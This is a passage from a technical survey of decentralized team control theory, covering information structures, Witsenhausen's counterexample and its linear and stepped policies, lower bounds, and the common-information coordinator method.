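In a nonlinear system, the later agent needs some other way to remove the earlier action's effect from its observation, and this may be impossible. For example, if agent 1 closes the shutter of agent 2's camera, agent 2 cannot recover the picture it would have seen, even if it knows exactly why agent 1 closed it. Yüksel and Saldi describe extensions to nonlinear systems that meet restrictive invertibility conditions.

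The reduction preserves the best joint policy, but not always person-by-person optimality. Suppose both agents see $x$ exactly, agent 2 also sees $u_1$, and the cost is the same as before. The optimum is $u_1 = u_2 = -x/3$, with a cost of $x^2/3$. Suppose instead that agent 1 always plays 0, and agent 2 plays $-x/2$ if it sees $u_1 = 0$ and $+x$ otherwise. The cost is then $x^2/2$. Agent 2's action is the best reply to $u_1 = 0$, and if agent 1 plays anything else the cost rises to at least $3x^2$. This joint policy is therefore person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal. In the static version, agent 2's rule depends on $x$ alone, so agent 2 cannot respond to a change in $u_1$.

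*Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* (2019) uses Ho and Chu's reduction and Radner's theorem to shorten a proof for linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams. The proof shows that a policy is person-by-person optimal and concludes from this alone that it is team-optimal. That conclusion relies on the person-by-person optimal policy being unique, and the threat makes it non-unique.

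### When the missing information would not help

Partial nestedness is sufficient but not necessary for a linear optimum. Mahajan and Yüksel describe a wider condition, *stochastic nestedness*, which Yüksel introduced in 2009 and which depends on the probabilities as well as on who knows what. In their example, $x$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent Gaussian variables. Agent 1 sees $x + w_1 + w_2$ and chooses $u_1$. Agent 2 sees $x + w_1$ and $u_1$, and chooses $u_2$. The cost is $E[(x+u_1+u_2)^2 + u_1^2]$.

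The structure is nonclassical because agent 2 sees $u_1$ but not the observation behind it. That observation would not help agent 2, because it equals something agent 2 already knows plus unrelated noise. To solve the problem, the designer first assumes that agent 2 also sees agent 1's observation. This cannot raise the optimal cost, and it makes the structure partially nested, so a linear policy is optimal. That policy does not use the extra observation, so it is also feasible, and therefore optimal, in the original problem. If all the variances are 1, agent 1 does nothing, agent 2 plays $-(x+w_1)/2$, and the cost is 0.5.

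If the two observations are exchanged, the team has no optimal policy. Let agent 1 see $x + w_1$, and let agent 2 see $x+w_1+w_2$ and $u_1$. If agent 1 does nothing, the best cost is 2/3. If it sets $u_1$ to one hundredth of its observation, agent 2 can multiply $u_1$ by 100 and recover the observation exactly, which lowers the cost to 0.5002. With one thousandth, the cost is 0.500002. Smaller nonzero multiples bring the cost closer to 0.5, but a multiple of zero takes it back to 2/3, and no policy reaches 0.5.

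### Choosing what to share

The designer of a real system can often decide which data the agents send each other. Giving agents more information cannot hurt a team if sharing it carries no penalty, but it can turn an easy problem into a hard one. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) studies linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams that start with a partially nested structure and can share more data at a penalty.

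In one of their examples, sharing choices makes the optimal rule nonlinear. Agent 1 sees two independent standard normal numbers and chooses a single number, which does not affect the system. Agent 2 must match both of the original numbers. The structure is partially nested as long as agent 2 does not see agent 1's choice. But suppose that sharing this choice adds nothing to the team's cost, while sharing the two original numbers directly adds 1. Agent 1 can then encode both numbers in its choice, for instance by interleaving their digits, and agent 2 can decode them, so the total cost is zero. A linear rule can convey only one linear combination of the two numbers, which leaves an expected cost of 1.

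You and Zhang rule out such cases with two conditions. No agent may later receive a record of an action that has no effect on the system, and any action that does have an effect must show up in at least one teammate's next observation. If the team also starts with a partially nested structure and fixes its sharing schedule in advance, the structure stays partially nested under every schedule, and a linear control policy is optimal. For each schedule, You and Zhang compute this policy with Riccati equations, matrix formulas that work backwards from the last time step. Solving Ho and Chu's static problem directly, in one piece, can become too large a computation to be practical.

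In their worked example, two agents act over two steps, and each sees the other's observations one step late unless the other shares them immediately, at a cost of 0.2 per observation. There are 16 possible schedules of who shares at which step. In the best one, agent 1 shares at the first step and agent 2 at the second, for a total cost of 46.347, of which 0.4 is for communication. In experiments with three agents, lowering the communication cost led the agents to share more and reduced the total cost. However, the Riccati equations solve the control problem for only one schedule at a time, and the number of schedules doubles with every item that an agent might share. Three agents that each decide at seven steps whether to share an observation have about two million possible schedules.

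Partial nestedness can also fail when agents use their private data to decide whether to share. The decision itself then reveals something about the data behind it, which teammates may not know. You and Zhang avoid this problem by letting the decision depend only on what all agents already know.

### Replacing an observation with independent noise

In the nonclassical dam example, keeper 3 cannot subtract keeper 1's release because it does not know reading 1. In 1988 Witsenhausen published a different reduction that often works even in such cases. It keeps the agents' rules unchanged and changes the probabilities and the cost.

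For example, suppose agent 1 sends 0 or 1, and agent 2 receives it correctly with probability 0.9. We can replace what agent 2 receives with a fair coin flip that is independent of what agent 1 sent. If we also multiply the team's cost by 1.8 when the flip matches what agent 1 sent and by 0.2 when it does not, the expected cost is unchanged, because $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$ and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. No action now affects anyone's observation, so the team is static.

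Gaussian noise works the same way. Suppose agent 1's action puts the system at position $x_1$, and agent 2 sees $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is standard normal. The density of $y$ is $\varphi(y - x_1)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and

$$\frac{\varphi(y-x_1)}{\varphi(y)} = \frac{e^{-(y-x_1)^2/2}}{e^{-y^2/2}} = e^{\,x_1 y - x_1^2/2}.$$

If $c$ is the original cost, then

$$E[c] = E^{\circ}\big[c \; e^{\,x_1 y - x_1^2/2}\big],$$

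where $E^{\circ}$ is the expectation when $y$ is a standard normal variable independent of everything else. If $x_1 = 2$, the factor is about 7.4 for $y = 2$, which is a likely reading in the original problem, and about 0.14 for $y = 0$, which is an unlikely one. Its average is 1.

Each agent can use the same rules in both problems, and every joint policy has the same cost in both. The reduction therefore preserves both team-optimal and person-by-person optimal policies. With several agents, the designer multiplies the cost by one factor for each observation.

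For each observation, the method needs one fixed reference distribution, such as the fair coin, relative to which the observation has a density whatever the earlier agents do. Yüksel and Saldi note that a suitable distribution always exists if the observation's possible values can be listed, even if the list is infinite. It may not exist if agent 2 sees a continuous action exactly. Then $y_2 = u_1$, so the distribution of $y_2$ given $u_1$ puts all its weight on the point $u_1$, and no single reference distribution gives it a density for every possible $u_1$.

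### Proving that a best policy exists

The team whose signal can always shrink further has no optimal policy, so the existence of one has to be proved. A standard proof takes a sequence of joint policies with ever lower costs and shows that it has a limit that is also a permitted policy. In teams, the limit may not be permitted. Suppose two agents both see the same random number between 0 and 1, and in the $n$-th policy each plays the number's $n$-th binary digit. As $n$ grows, the digit becomes unrelated to any fixed feature of the number, so in the limit the agents act as if they followed a shared coin toss, which isn't permitted because they have no shared coin.

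*A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (Saldi, 2017) avoids this by defining convergence separately for each agent's policy, so that in the limit each agent's action still depends only on its own observation. The proof for static teams requires, among other things, that a small change in the state of the world only slightly changes the distribution of each observation, as is the case with Gaussian noise. Saldi then uses Witsenhausen's reduction to extend the result to some dynamic teams, including Witsenhausen's 1968 problem and a problem in which a signal passes through a relay. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) notes that the reduced team may violate the conditions of a theorem about static teams even if the original cost is well behaved, and therefore adds assumptions about the cost.

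The reduction also lets the designer approximate an optimal policy by rounding the observations and actions to a finite grid, solving the finite problem, and using the result in the original one. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* gives conditions under which the cost of the resulting policy approaches the optimum as the grid becomes finer. For partially nested teams, it uses Ho and Chu's reduction instead. Because that reduction leaves the cost unchanged, the same conditions apply directly.

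### The new cost is generally not convex

Radner's theorem requires a convex cost, and the extra factor usually makes the cost nonconvex. Suppose $c = 1$ and $y = 0$. The new cost is then $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which is 0.61 at $x_1 = -1$, 1 at $x_1 = 0$ and 0.61 at $x_1 = 1$. A convex cost cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Since the new problem is static but not convex, agents who improve their rules one at a time can still get stuck at a joint policy that is not optimal. The finite problems on the grid remain hard to solve for the same reason.

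*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) uses the method without assuming convexity to derive equations that every person-by-person optimal policy must satisfy, for a broad class of dynamic teams. If the new cost is convex, any solution to these equations is team-optimal. The paper applies the equations to Witsenhausen's 1968 problem, in which agent 1 incurs a cost for moving a random starting position and agent 2 tries to match the new position after observing it with noise. In one setting, the numerical solution is almost identical to the best linear policy, and both have a cost of 0.4185.

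In the most studied setting, Telsang and colleagues found a nonlinear solution in which agent 1 moves the system close to one of seven positions, at a cost of 0.171. When they evaluated seven slightly different positions from an earlier numerical search in the same way, they got a lower cost, 0.16, even though those positions did not satisfy their approximate equations. They attribute the mismatch to the approximation, which replaces integrals with sums over seven points and is inaccurate for rules that jump. Even an exact solution to the equations might not be optimal, because the cost is not convex and the equations give only a necessary condition for optimality.

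## When an action changes what a teammate sees: Witsenhausen's problem

Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 problem has two agents, and each acts once. A number $x_0$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Agent 1 sees $x_0$ exactly and moves it to $x_1$, which costs $k^2(x_1-x_0)^2$. Agent 2 then sees $y = x_1 + v$, where the error $v$ is standard normal, and chooses a number $u_2$ as close to $x_1$ as it can. The team wants to minimise

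$$J = k^2 E\big[(x_1-x_0)^2\big] + E\big[(x_1-u_2)^2\big].$$

Agent 1 thus has a perfect sensor and an expensive motor, while agent 2 has a noisy sensor and a free motor. (In the original version agent 2 shifts the state by $-u_2$ and wants to bring it to zero, which comes to the same thing.)

If agent 2 also knew $x_0$, the cost would be zero, because agent 1 could leave the state alone and agent 2 could play $u_2 = x_0$. But agent 2 does not know $x_0$, and its reading depends on what agent 1 did with it, so the information structure is nonclassical.

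For any rule $x_1 = f(x_0)$ that agent 1 follows, agent 2's best reply is the average value of $x_1$ given its reading $y$, $E[x_1 \mid y]$. The designer therefore only has to find $f$. For the most studied values of $k$ and $\sigma$, nobody has found the best $f$.

### Signalling through the state

Agent 1's move changes the state and therefore what agent 2 observes. Suppose agent 1 always moves $x_0$ to the nearest of a few values that lie far apart. Agent 2 can then tell from a noisy reading which value agent 1 chose, and so knows $x_1$ almost exactly. This is *signalling*, in which an agent acts to inform a teammate by changing what the teammate observes. The two agents have no separate channel, so agent 1 can send a message only by moving the state, which adds to the team's loss.

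Signalling helps when $k$ is small, because the penalty for moving the state is then small compared with the penalty for misjudging it. The standard case in the literature is $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$.

### The best linear policy

Suppose agent 1 multiplies the state by a fixed number, $x_1 = \alpha x_0$. In the standard case $k^2\sigma^2 = 1$, and the cost under agent 2's best reply is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{25\alpha^2}{1+25\alpha^2}.$$

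If agent 1 does nothing ($\alpha = 1$), the cost is $25/26$, or about 0.9615. If it moves every state to zero ($\alpha = 0$), agent 2 has nothing left to estimate and the cost is 1. Zhu and Başar (2026) show in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that the minimum over linear rules is exactly 0.96. Two rules reach it, $\alpha \approx 0.958$, where agent 1 barely changes the state, and $\alpha \approx 0.042$, where it moves the state almost to zero. Two linear rules also tie for the minimum whenever $k\sigma = 1$ and $k$ is below one half, and the best linear cost is then $1-k^2$.

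The problem is not convex, because the rule halfway between these two, $x_1 = 0.5\,x_0$, has a cost of 1.112, which is higher than the cost of either.

Agent-by-agent improvement gets stuck here too. If agent 2 uses a linear rule $u_2 = by$, then agent 1, having seen $x_0$, chooses $x_1$ to minimise

$$k^2(x_1-x_0)^2 + (1-b)^2x_1^2 + b^2,$$

and the solution is proportional to $x_0$. If agent 1 uses a linear rule, everything is Gaussian and agent 2's best reply is linear. A team that starts with agent 1 idle therefore never leaves the linear policies, however often the agents take turns. Its coefficient $\alpha$ goes from 1 to 0.964, then 0.959, and settles at 0.958. The resulting joint policy is person-by-person optimal at a cost of 0.96, nearly six times the best cost known.

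### Steps instead of lines

Witsenhausen's nonlinear policy moves $x_0$ to $+5$ if it is positive and to $-5$ if it is negative. The average distance of $x_0$ from zero is $5\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 3.99$, so agent 1's moves cost

$$0.04 \times (25 - 10 \times 3.99 + 25) \approx 0.404.$$

Agent 2 can mistake one value for the other only if the error exceeds 5, which happens about three times in ten million. Agent 2's part of the cost is about 0.00002. The total, 0.404, is less than half the cost of the best linear policy.

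Since the average distance from zero is about 4, moving to values near $\pm4$ costs less than moving to $\pm5$. Zhu and Başar prove in two lines that using $\pm4$ beats every linear policy. Agent 1's moves cost less than 0.3634. Even if agent 2 just guesses 4 times the sign of its reading, its error costs less than 0.0108, so the total is below 0.3742. The best pair of values and the best guesses reduce the total to about 0.365.

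More values shorten agent 1's moves but bring the values closer together, which makes misreadings more likely. The search for the best compromise has occupied people for decades. In the table below, "steps" are the flat or nearly flat stretches in the graph of $x_1$ against $x_0$, counted over the whole line. (Papers often count only the positive half, so their "3.5-step" policy has seven steps.)

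| Agent 1's policy | Team cost, $k=0.2$, $\sigma=5$ |
|---|---|
| best linear rule | 0.96 |
| two flat steps at ±5 | 0.40425 |
| two flat steps near ±4 | 0.365 |
| four steps | 0.190 |
| five sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| seven sloped steps | 0.16708 |
| eight sloped steps | 0.16692319 |
| ten sloped steps | 0.16692291 |

Most of the lower rows come from a list in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014), whose own search produced the last two. The list gives 0.961852 for the best linear rule, which is slightly too high. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) had reached 0.16692462 with eight steps, using an iterative method borrowed from the design of communication codes.

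In 2001, Lee, Lau and Ho found levels of 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9 for the seven-step policy. Neighbouring levels are about 6.6 apart, so agent 2 misreads one only when its observation is off by more than about 3.3. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2020) lists Lee, Lau and Ho's cost as 0.132 for agent 1's moves and 0.035 for agent 2's errors.

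The steps slope slightly upwards, for a reason that a short calculation brings out. Suppose agent 2 guesses $s$ whenever its reading is near the level $s$. Leaving misreadings aside, agent 1 should minimise $k^2(x_1-x_0)^2 + (x_1-s)^2$, and the solution is

$$x_1 = \frac{s + k^2x_0}{1+k^2}.$$

For $k = 0.2$ the slope is about 0.04. Agent 1 stops slightly short of the level, which saves about 4% on each move after counting agent 2's extra error.

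Mehmetoglu and colleagues avoided bad local minima by randomising. Their method first assigns each value of $x_0$ to several linear pieces with different probabilities, and it minimises the cost minus a "temperature" times the randomness of these assignments. At a high temperature all the pieces coincide, which gives one step on each side of zero. As the temperature falls, pieces split at critical points, and each split adds a step. At zero temperature every $x_0$ belongs to a single piece. Going from eight pieces to ten lowers the cost by only 0.0000003, because the extra pieces cover values of $x_0$ that almost never occur.

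None of these searches rules out a better policy. The rounding method in *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* applies to this problem and can in principle get as close to the optimum as desired, but the finite problem it produces is too hard to solve exactly at any useful size.

### The problem as moving a heap of probability

Agent 2's error depends on agent 1's rule only through the distribution $Q$ of $x_1$. The designer can therefore choose $Q$ first and then look for the cheapest way to turn the distribution of $x_0$ into $Q$. Finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another is known as *optimal transport*. Yihong Wu and Sergio Verdú put the problem in this form in 2011, and Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, start from it:

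$$J^* = \min_Q \Big\{ k^2\, W_2^2\big(\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\,Q\big) + \mathrm{mmse}(Q) \Big\}.$$

Here $W_2^2$ is the smallest mean squared distance needed to turn a normal distribution into $Q$, and $\mathrm{mmse}(Q)$ is agent 2's mean squared error with the best possible estimate. For Witsenhausen's two values ±5, $W_2^2$ is about 10.1 and $\mathrm{mmse}(Q)$ is about 0.00002.

On a line, moving probability in order minimises the mean squared distance moved. The lowest tenth of the values of $x_0$ goes to the lowest tenth of $Q$, and so on upwards. An optimal $f$ therefore never decreases, so a designer can ignore any rule that does.

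This form also shows where convexity fails. Suppose a coin toss decides whether $x_1$ comes from a distribution $Q_1$ or from $Q_2$. An agent that sees the result estimates $x_1$ at least as well as one that does not, so the error for the mixture is at least the average of the two errors. The error term is therefore concave in $Q$, while the transport term is convex. Their sum can have many local minima, and the relative weight of the two terms depends on $k$.

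### How bad linear policies can be

Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai showed in 1999 that the ratio of the best linear policy's cost to a stepped policy's cost can be arbitrarily large. Their stepped policy uses levels spaced $B$ apart. If $\sigma$ is much larger than $B$, then $x_0$ is roughly uniform between two neighbouring boundaries, and agent 1's expected cost is about $k^2B^2/12$. Agent 2 misreads a level only if its observation error exceeds $B/2$, which becomes extremely rare as $B$ grows. As $k$ shrinks towards 0, with $\sigma = 1/k$ and $B$ growing slowly, both parts of the stepped policy's cost go to 0, while the best linear cost, $1-k^2$, goes to 1.

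*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives an example with $k = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 500$. The best linear policy has a cost close to 1. If agent 1 instead moves the state to the nearest of a set of levels spaced $B \approx 9.92$ apart, the total cost is 0.00089, less than a thousandth as much. Agent 1's moves account for 0.00082 of that total, as the formula $k^2B^2/12$ predicts.

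A stepped policy could still be far from optimal, and ruling that out takes a lower bound that holds for every policy. One such bound appears in Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* Let $P$ be the mean squared distance that agent 1 moves the state. The mean square of $x_1$ is then at most $(\sigma+\sqrt P)^2$. Information theory sets a limit on how well anybody can estimate $x_0$ from a reading with unit Gaussian noise. If the mean square of $x_1$ is $V$, the mean squared error in estimating $x_0$ is at least $\sigma^2/(1+V)$. Since $x_1$ is typically within $\sqrt P$ of $x_0$, an extremely good estimate of $x_1$ would also be too good an estimate of $x_0$. Agent 2's root-mean-square error is therefore at least

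$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{(\sigma+\sqrt P)^2+1}} - \sqrt P,$$

or zero if this is negative. Squaring it, adding $k^2P$ and choosing the $P$ that makes the sum smallest gives a cost that no policy can beat. In the standard case it comes to about 0.028, a sixth of the best known cost.

For very small $k$ and large $\sigma$, however, the ratio between the stepped policies' cost and this bound grows without limit. The bound treats noise as if it could be averaged over many readings, but agent 2 has only one reading, which may have an unusually large error. Grover and colleagues derived a bound that accounts for such errors. In their numerical evaluation, the cost of policies with evenly spaced levels was never more than eight times the new bound, for any $k$ and $\sigma$. In the example with $\sigma = 500$, the ratio is below three.

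They had started from a version of the problem in which $x_0$ is a long list of independent numbers and the agents act on the whole list. Noise averages out over a long list, which makes the problem easier to analyse. As the list grows, policies built from codes come within a factor of 2 of the optimum, and a later, tighter lower bound reduced the factor to 1.3. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) studies a variant where agent 1 must act on each number before seeing the next. It determines which pairs of moving cost and estimation error the two agents can achieve.

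### Where linear policies are optimal

In October 2026 Yikai Lu and Tongxin Li settled when a linear policy is the best of all policies. There is a threshold $k_c(\sigma)$. If $k$ is at or above it, the optimal policy is linear and essentially unique. If $k$ is below it, every optimal policy is nonlinear. The threshold is zero for $\sigma \le 1/2$, so with so little uncertainty linear policies are always optimal. For larger $\sigma$ it is

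$$k_c(\sigma) = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad \text{where } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1$$

and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. This gives 1.57 at $\sigma = 1$, 1.88 at $\sigma=2$ and 1.98 at $\sigma = 5$, and it approaches 2 as $\sigma$ grows. The standard case, with $k=0.2$, lies far below the threshold. Above it, when $\sigma=5$, moving the state is so expensive that agent 1 shifts $x_0$ by less than 0.04% of its value.

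Half of the proof is a construction that improves on a linear rule in the far tail. In the standard case, the linear rule is $x_1 = 0.958\,x_0$. For a very large number $T$, agent 1 instead moves $x_0$ to exactly $1.1T$ whenever $x_0$ is at least $T$, and agent 2 instead guesses $1.1T$ whenever its reading falls within $0.1T$ of that value.

A normal variable that exceeds a very large $T$ almost always exceeds it only slightly, so agent 1's move is about $0.1T$ and adds about $0.0004T^2$ to the cost. Agent 2's error is nearly always zero. Under the linear rule, the cost in the same cases is about $0.0017T^2$. The new rule raises the cost when a reading near $1.1T$ comes from a smaller $x_0$, but for large enough $T$ such readings are far rarer than the cases that improve.

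The same construction works for other values of $k$ and $\sigma$ unless

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1/\sigma^2} \;\ge\; 1 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}.$$

The other half of the proof starts from the transport form. If the best linear rule satisfies this inequality, every distribution $Q$ other than the Gaussian one that this rule produces gives a strictly higher cost. The threshold is exact because the construction fails under the same condition that makes the linear rule optimal.

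The gains in the tail can be too small to notice. Telsang and colleagues' numerical solution almost matched the best linear policy at $k = \sigma = 1$, and they took linear policies to be optimal there. But the threshold at $\sigma = 1$ is 1.57, so some nonlinear policy is strictly better. Lu and Li had the same difficulty when they tested the theorem by direct search, which found a better nonlinear policy for only 39 of the 106 pairs of $k$ and $\sigma$ below the threshold. It found none for the 86 pairs above. Another 2026 paper, Quanyan Zhu's *From optimal transport to optimal quantization*, analyses when the Gaussian solution is stable against small changes. Lu and Li point out that such stability does not make it the best solution overall.

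### What an optimal policy cannot look like

Lu and Li also prove that, below the threshold, no optimal policy has a *tame* description. The word comes from a branch of geometry that studies functions without infinite wiggling. A function is tame if it can be defined in some system of functions and sets where every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials and exponentials are tame, and so are functions made by joining finitely many pieces of them, such as a staircase with ten sloped steps. The sine function on the whole line is not tame, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points, and neither is a staircase with infinitely many steps.

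Tame functions eventually stop alternating between rising and falling. Lu and Li show that $f(x)/x$ stays between fixed bounds when $f$ is optimal, so if an optimal $f$ were tame, this ratio would approach a limit as $x$ grows. The construction in the tail rules out every possible limit when $k$ is below the threshold. The ratio must therefore keep swinging between two different values, both as $x$ goes to infinity and as it goes to negative infinity. An endless staircase in which each step's width is a fixed fraction of its distance from zero would behave like this.

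Every policy in the table of costs above consists of finitely many straight pieces, so none is exactly optimal. Policies that come from rounding to a finite grid are also tame, so tame policies can get arbitrarily close to the optimal cost without reaching it.

The theorem does not give the optimal policy below the threshold, its cost, or the locations of its steps. In the standard case, it does not show how far the optimal cost lies below 0.16692291. Lu and Li conjecture that the complexity of the optimal policies is also a serious obstacle to finding exact bounds on the cost, and expect numerical approximation to remain the practical approach.

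### Longer chains of agents

Zhu and Başar's November 2026 paper extends Witsenhausen's problem to a longer chain of agents. Agent 1 sees the starting state exactly. Each later agent sees only its own noisy reading of the state its predecessor left. An agent in the middle must use a single action both to interpret its predecessor's signal and to send one to its successor. All agents except the last are penalised for their moves, and the last tries to bring the state to zero.

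Zhu and Başar restrict every agent except the last to linear rules. The state then stays Gaussian, so its variance is all that matters for the agents further down the chain, and the designer can find the best coefficients by working backwards with that one number. Three agents with $k = 0.2$, $\sigma=5$ and unit noise have three separate local minima:

| Division of labour | Agent 1's effort | Agent 2's effort | Final error | Total |
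|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 removes almost everything | 0.909 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.958 |
| agents 1 and 2 share the work | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.492 | 0.901 |
| agents 1 and 2 do almost nothing | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.958 |

Sharing the work is the best of the three only when the starting variance $\sigma^2$ lies between about 21.9 and 28.2. At either end of that range, the best coefficients jump from one pattern to another. Zhu and Başar also prove that, for any number of agents, the advantage of the best linear policy over doing nothing until the last step vanishes as $\sigma$ grows.

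They leave open how far a linear chain is from the optimum, but for three agents with these numbers, the two-agent results already show that the gap is large. Agent 1 can move the state to $\pm5$, agent 2 can do nothing, and agent 3 can do what agent 2 did in the original problem. The total cost is then 0.404, less than half that of the best linear policy, and the ten-step policy lowers it to 0.167.

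### Is the example typical?

Some nonclassical teams that are not stochastically nested also have a linear optimum. In 1987 Rajesh Bansal and Tamer Başar studied a family of two-agent problems like Witsenhausen's, and proved that a linear policy is optimal if the cost contains no product of the two agents' decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because $(x_1-u_2)^2$ includes the term $-2x_1u_2$.

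A small change to the cost shows why this matters. Let agent 2 estimate the original state $x_0$ instead of $x_1$, so that the cost is

$$k^2E\big[(x_1-x_0)^2\big] + E\big[(x_0-u_2)^2\big],$$

and leave everything else as it was. Let $V$ again be the mean square of $x_1$. Agent 2's mean squared error is at least $\sigma^2/(1+V)$, by the same limit from information theory as before. Agent 1's mean squared move is at least $(\sqrt V-\sigma)^2$. The linear rule $x_1 = (\sqrt V/\sigma)\,x_0$ meets both limits at once, so no other rule with the same $V$ can beat it. With $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$ the best choice is $x_1 \approx 1.37\,x_0$, at a cost of about 0.659. Agent 1 amplifies the state, and the noise matters less. Amplifying doesn't help in Witsenhausen's problem, because there the signal is also the quantity that agent 2 has to match, and it grows too.

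At a symposium in 2009, the control theorist John Doyle raised two objections to the example, and Grover and Sahai wrote their paper in reply. One was that engineers can usually install a communication link between two controllers. Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall had shown that linear policies are optimal if the link is fast enough, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity. But real links are noisy and limited in capacity, and Nuno Martins showed that over a noisy link, some nonlinear policies that ignore the link beat linear policies that use it. Grover and Sahai explain that a linear policy wastes the link by sending mostly the coarse part of the state, which agent 2 can already estimate from its own reading. They report that for any link of finite capacity, signalling policies can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

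Doyle also objected to the use of averages and Gaussian noise. Rotkowitz had also shown that linear policies are optimal if the team minimises the worst possible ratio of the cost to the size of the disturbances, with no assumption about how large $x_0$ and the noise are likely to be. Grover and Sahai answer that engineers normally have a rough idea of how large the noise gets, and that this is enough to make signalling worthwhile. Suppose the size of the noise never exceeds a known number $a$. If agent 1 moves the state to the nearest of a set of levels $2a$ apart, agent 2 can always tell which level it is. Agent 1 never has to move the state by more than $a$, so the total cost is at most $k^2a^2$. For uniform noise with variance 1, $a = \sqrt3$, and with $k = 0.2$ the cost is at most 0.12. Linear policies for both agents still cost at least 0.96 when $\sigma=5$, because their cost depends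 only on the variances. The advantage of stepped policies over linear ones can again be arbitrarily large, even if the team minimises the worst-case cost within the known bound instead of the average.

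## Planning from the information that all agents share

In Witsenhausen's problem the agents share only their plan. Most real teams share more, such as a broadcast price, a view of each other's actions, or measurements that arrive late. A designer can use the information that all agents share to turn the team's planning problem into a problem for a single decision maker. The solution is then optimal for the team, not just person-by-person optimal.

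### Beliefs about beliefs

In a small example, a hidden state is 0 or 1 and never changes. At each step, two agents each receive a new private bit that matches the state with probability 0.8, with independent errors. Each agent then names a state. The team earns a reward of 1 if both name the true state and 0 otherwise, but the agents do not observe the reward.

A single agent could handle such a problem with dynamic programming by replacing its history with its *belief*, the probability of each state given that history, and planning as if the belief were the state. This single-agent problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

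The method fails with two agents. Suppose both states are equally likely and agent 1 sees a 1. It believes the state is 1 with probability 0.8, but naming 1 is rewarded only if agent 2 names it too. Agent 1 can calculate that agent 2's bit is also 1 with probability 0.68. How agent 2 uses that bit depends on what it expects agent 1 to do, and therefore on its beliefs about agent 1's bit. Agent 1 then needs beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end.

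Mahajan and Mannan consider two ways to stop this regress. One is to solve a separate dynamic program for each agent while holding its teammates' rules fixed. This guarantees only person-by-person optimality.

Planning from shared information uses one dynamic program for the whole team. Every agent must be able to follow the program, so its planning state can contain only what all of them know. But if the agents chose their actions from that state alone, they would ignore their private information. At each step, the program must therefore choose a function for each agent that maps its private information to an action.

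### An imaginary coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, built a general method on this idea. They split what each agent knows into *common information*, which all agents know and never forget, and private information, which is the rest. Agents add to the common information by a protocol fixed in advance.

They then imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information. It chooses a *prescription* $\gamma^i$ for each agent, a rule that assigns an action to every possible value $\ell^i$ of the agent's private information. Each step runs as follows.

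1. The coordinator holds a *common belief* $b(x,\ell)$, the probability of each combination of the state $x$ and all the agents' private information $\ell = (\ell^1,\dots,\ell^N)$.
2. It picks one prescription for each agent.
3. Each agent looks up its own private information and takes the action $u^i = \gamma^i(\ell^i)$.
4. The system moves, some new common information $z$ arrives, and the coordinator updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

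$$b'(x',\ell') \;\propto\; \sum_{x,\ell} b(x,\ell)\, P(x',\ell',z \mid x,\ell,\mathbf{u}), \qquad u^i = \gamma^i(\ell^i).$$

The coordinator is one decision maker that never forgets, so it faces a POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair $(x,\ell)$, and its "action" is the list of prescriptions. Ordinary dynamic programming then works backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(b) = \min_{\gamma^1,\dots,\gamma^N} E\big[\,c(x,\mathbf{u}) + V_{t+1}(b') \,\big|\, b,\gamma^1,\dots,\gamma^N\big].$$

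The coordinator must remember its prescriptions, because they determine what an observed action means. *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2014) illustrates this with a mobile phone network. Only the phone knows which cell it is in. It can register its location at a cost, and when a call comes in, the network must search the cells one by one. A prescription for the phone is in effect a list of the cells in which it should register. If the phone does not register, the network can infer that the phone is in none of those cells and search the others first.

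### The coordinator at work

In the example with the hidden bit, let $p$ be the common belief that the state is 1. An agent with one private bit has four possible prescriptions: name the bit, name its opposite, always name 1, or always name 0. Two agents therefore have 16 possible pairs of prescriptions, four of which matter for a single step.

| Prescriptions | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| both name their bits | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
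| both name 1 | $p$ |
| both name 0 | $1-p$ |
| one names its bit, the other names 1 | $0.8p$ |

The last pair is never better than both naming 1, and the remaining twelve are no better either. The best reward is therefore

$$V(p) = \max(0.64,\; p,\; 1-p).$$

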